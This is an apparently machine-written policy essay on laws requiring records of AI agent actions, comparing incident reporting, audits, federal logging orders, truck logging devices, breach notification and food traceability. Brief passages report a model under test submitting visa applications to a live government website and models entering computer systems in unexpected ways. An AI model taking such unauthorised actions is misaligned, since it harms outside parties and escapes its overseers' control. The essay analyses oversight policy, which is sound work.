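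The federal SAFE AI Act would require incident reports from frontier labs and impose civil penalties for violations, according to its sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider it the strongest of three federal bills, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Neither source mentions a duty to log what agents do. Congress has also been slow to vote on AI bills. As of September, none of the eleven that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

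The executive branch has moved faster on incident reports. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and it put a defense official in charge of designing the process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

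A duty to report incidents can, on its own, discourage record-keeping, because a firm can report only what it knows. Suppose the base firm had to report every incident it understood, and this raised its chance of being held liable from 70% to 90% if it kept records. Its yearly gain from keeping records would fall from 44,000 to 28,000. The duty would strengthen the incentive to keep records only if it also raised the chance of liability for firms without records from 20% to more than 28%. A law could do this by requiring firms to report incidents they cannot explain, or by penalizing them for not knowing what they should have recorded.

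### The audits in the White House accord

In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that called for an independent auditor to check whether each company's controls work. At a meeting in December, the companies agreed to hire the auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

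The controls are supposed to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer. Both companies had most of the relevant transcripts, so an auditor who asked whether anyone was reading them could have found an important weakness. The accord could therefore help companies that already keep many records review them better.

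The White House accord with major AI developers does little for anyone else. The government announced no enforcement mechanism, and deployers face no new federal rules (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord leaves room for Congress to turn its steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

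How much an audit can establish depends on what the auditor can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own statements. The paper also recommends that auditors return after major changes and serious incidents, because a conclusion about an AI system can be out of date within days.

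Audits may also be less reliable when the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59%. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

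The results may not fully carry over to AI companies, whose reputations are worth far more than an ordinary factory's and could suffer more from a false audit. But the experiment shows that an audit's terms can affect both the auditor's honesty and the audited company's behavior. Brundage and colleagues propose some of the same protections, including a body to oversee auditors and payment methods that make auditors less dependent on their clients.

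### Federal agencies that did not meet a logging order

In August 2021, after Russian hackers had spent months inside federal networks, the US Office of Management and Budget ordered federal agencies to keep better security logs. Its memorandum, M-21-31, specified which logs to collect and generally required agencies to keep them for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper archives.

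The memorandum ranked logs by importance and set three levels of achievement. Agencies had one year to reach the basic level, 18 months for the intermediate level and two years for the advanced level. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported on 23 of them. Only three had reached the advanced level by the August deadline, while three were at the basic level and 17 were below it.

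Agencies told the auditors they lacked staff and faced technical difficulties. This suggests that keeping good logs takes much more work and money than timing tests or storage prices imply, particularly for organizations with many old systems. The ratings may understate the agencies' progress, because an agency that collected almost every required log could still fail a level, and some of its logs would be useful in an investigation.

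Federal agencies' experience with M-21-31 shows that an order without a penalty or enough staff may not produce records, even when the government is ordering its own agencies. The White House accord could have the same weakness, because it relies on companies to comply voluntarily. Agencies are a poor model of a company facing a 2.12 million fine, however, because they do not have to earn a profit and M-21-31 did not threaten them with a fine.

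### Truck drivers who kept to their hours

The rule on electronic logs for truck drivers had much stronger enforcement. The US limits how many hours truckers may drive, and for decades many recorded their hours on paper, which was easy to falsify. Since December 2017, most have had to use a device connected to the engine. From April 2018, roadside inspectors could order drivers off the road if they didn't have one.

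*Unintended Responses to IT-enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) studied the rule's effects by comparing small trucking companies, which had to install the devices, with large ones, which had mostly installed them already. Violations of the hours limits fell sharply among the small companies. Accidents did not measurably fall, and drivers at small companies received more citations for speeding and other unsafe driving.

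Drivers paid by distance may have driven faster to make up for the hours they could no longer hide. If so, the rule reduced one kind of dangerous driving but increased another. Serious accidents are also rare and have many causes, so the study might have missed a small improvement. Either way, the number of violations was a misleading measure of safety.

A logging rule for agents could have a similar side effect. If employees must approve every email an agent sends, and the system records each approval, they may start approving emails without reading them. The log would look complete, but the check would be weaker. An inspector could look for this by measuring how long they take to approve each email, or by planting a few emails that employees should reject.

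The comparison with trucks is imperfect because the government expected the devices to prevent accidents, whereas agent records mainly reduce the cost of incidents and prevent repeats. The number of incidents counted could therefore stay the same, or rise as firms noticed more of them, even if the law was working. A better test would be whether firms found the cause sooner and had fewer repeat incidents from the same fault.

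### Laws that make firms announce breaches

Breach notification laws require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their data. California's took effect in 2003, and other states followed at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses these differences in timing to estimate the laws' effect. Based on complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, it finds that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6.1% on average.

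The estimated 6.1% reduction in identity theft is one of the few estimates of how a disclosure rule affected harm to outsiders rather than compliance. It may be too low if the laws also made victims more likely to report identity theft, or too high if states that passed the laws early were also improving consumer protection in other ways. In the base example, outsiders' expected losses are 200,000 a year when the firm has no records. Reducing those losses by 6.1% would save outsiders about 12,000 a year, a tenth of what full records would save.

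The laws may have worked by pushing companies to improve their security to avoid an embarrassing announcement, or by prompting people who received a notice to protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, Murciano-Goroff examined the first possibility by tracking the age of the software on companies' web servers, and found only a modest shift to newer versions. Companies may also have invested in precautions that outsiders can't see, including logs, but his result is some reason to think that consumers' own precautions account for part of the reduction.

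Notification rules can also give firms a direct reason to keep records. Under US health privacy rules, an improper disclosure of patient data counts as a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that anyone compromised the data. A hospital whose log shows that an intruder opened 40 files may have to notify only those 40 patients, while a hospital without a log may have to notify everyone in its database. This presumption works like the adverse presumption in the previous section, except that the hospital bears the cost even if no one sues.

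### The case against compulsory food tracing

Golan, Krissoff and colleagues (2003), economists at the US Department of Agriculture, argued in *Traceability for Food Safety and Quality Assurance* that a general law requiring traceability records is usually an inefficient remedy for poor record-keeping. They accepted that food companies may keep too few records, because the public bears costs of illness, innocent competitors lose sales and a company can benefit from staying anonymous.

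Golan and colleagues mainly argue that a law requiring tracing records specifies a method instead of a result. The government wants unsafe food off the shelves quickly. One company may do this most cheaply by keeping detailed records and withdrawing a single batch, while another may find it cheaper to close the plant and recall everything. A limit on how long a recall takes would let each company choose. Golan and colleagues mention that outside auditors already run timed practice recalls. A law that prescribed one system would also force companies that already keep good records to replace them.

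They would rather increase the chance that unsafe producers get caught. Public laboratories can compare bacteria from patients in different places, recognize an outbreak and help trace it to its source. Companies that expect outbreaks to be traced have a stronger reason to keep records, because precise records make a recall smaller.

That alternative is less promising for AI agents. Investigators can genetically match bacteria from a contaminated product without the company's help, but a misdirected payment or a bad email usually carries no comparable mark. Recalling everything is also a weaker substitute, because switching off an agent can stop further harm but doesn't give a victim an account of what happened. The government can require firms to be able to answer certain questions without prescribing how they do it.

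Outside tracing was not fully reliable for food either. *Food safety, reputation, and regulation* (Bovay, 2022) describes outbreaks linked to spinach in 2006 and tomatoes in 2008 that authorities could not immediately trace to their source. Delay can be expensive for innocent producers. After the 2008 Chinese milk contamination scandal, export revenues fell by 54% for dairy firms without contamination and by 84% for contaminated firms. These losses support the view that tracing has large external benefits, but they don't show that compulsory records are the cheapest way to obtain them.

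Bovay also reports a study of more than 1,100 Chinese seafood vendors. Adopting some form of tracing could exempt them from punishment after a safety problem, but only about a third had done so. Vendors were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to adopt it where inspections were frequent and markets posted the results at their gates. If a failed inspection cost the base firm 1 million in lost business, the necessary fine would fall from 2.12 million to 1.12 million. Many deployers have no similar place to post results for customers, but business customers could ask for them before signing a contract.

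The United States eventually made record-keeping compulsory for riskier foods. A 2011 food safety law led to a rule, published in 2022, that covers foods such as leafy greens, soft cheese and shell eggs, though some very small producers are exempt. Companies must record specified facts at points such as harvesting, packing and shipping, and give them to the Food and Drug Administration within 24 hours of a request. The 24-hour deadline is similar to the speed test that Golan and colleagues wanted.

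The food traceability rule has no track record yet. Companies were supposed to comply by January 2026, but the industry said it needed more time, and Congress told the FDA not to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028, more than 17 years after the original law. Bovay found no improvement in the safety of fresh produce after the government introduced a related rule, the Produce Safety Rule. But he notes that estimates of food poisoning from germs caught in the United States range from 26 million to 74 million cases a year, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

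### Testing whether the records work

A firm facing an inspection will look for the cheapest log that passes. Suppose the base firm can buy one for 30,000 a year that looks complete but lacks approvals, which makes it useless after an incident. Full records would cost the firm a net 106,000, so it would buy the cheap log. The law would then cost society 30,000 a year and achieve nothing. The result would be the same if a vendor provided only the required minimum.

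An inspector could catch logs that leave out approvals by asking the firm to reconstruct past actions instead of checking that logging is switched on. For instance, the inspector could pick ten of the agent's emails at random and give the firm 24 hours to show who or what authorized each one. A log without approvals would fail immediately. A firm with complete records for 90% of its emails would pass all ten checks only about 35% of the time. The firm could still choose its own software, as Golan and colleagues would prefer, but it would have to record approvals.

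This test also exposes less private information than a demand for complete logs, because the regulator sees only ten emails and the firm can hide details that don't affect the answer. The AI Act partly addresses the conflict between keeping logs and protecting privacy by making its minimum retention period subject to data protection law.

Small firms still face the fixed cost. Full records at a company with a tenth of the base firm's losses would produce only 18,000 a year in social benefits, so requiring it to spend 150,000 would be wasteful. But many small firms use the same agent platform. If the platform built record-keeping into its product for 1.5 million a year and spread the cost over 100 such customers, each would pay 15,000, and the requirement would be worthwhile. A law could therefore require platforms to supply the record fields and deployers to keep them switched on.

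### Choosing which agents to cover

A law that requires records can work considerably better if the duty depends on a firm's risk. In the insurance example, half the firms have a 1% yearly chance of an incident and half have a 3% chance. If all must record, society gains 120,000 a year from each risky firm and loses 60,000 on each safe one, for an average gain of 30,000 per firm. If only the risky firms must record, the average across all firms doubles to 60,000. Covering only the firms the regulator considers risky is still better than covering everyone as long as the regulator misjudges fewer than a third of firms.

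Aviation and car safety already use graded certification, in which more dangerous functions need stronger evidence. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI agents eventually have something similar. The survey concerns power grids, vehicles and similar systems, where engineers can often define an unacceptable failure in advance. That is harder for an office agent that handles both invoices and customer complaints.

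Current laws in Europe sort AI systems by intended use, while those in the United States sort them mainly by the power of the model and the size of its developer. Neither approach measures the danger from an ordinary agent well. A modest model that can send payments and read a whole customer database may be riskier than a much more capable one that can only draft text for an employee. A rule based on what an agent is allowed to do would match the risk better, and could require approval records for payments, deletions and messages sent outside the company. The regulator would have to keep up with changes, though, because an employee can move an agent into a higher-risk category by connecting one more tool.
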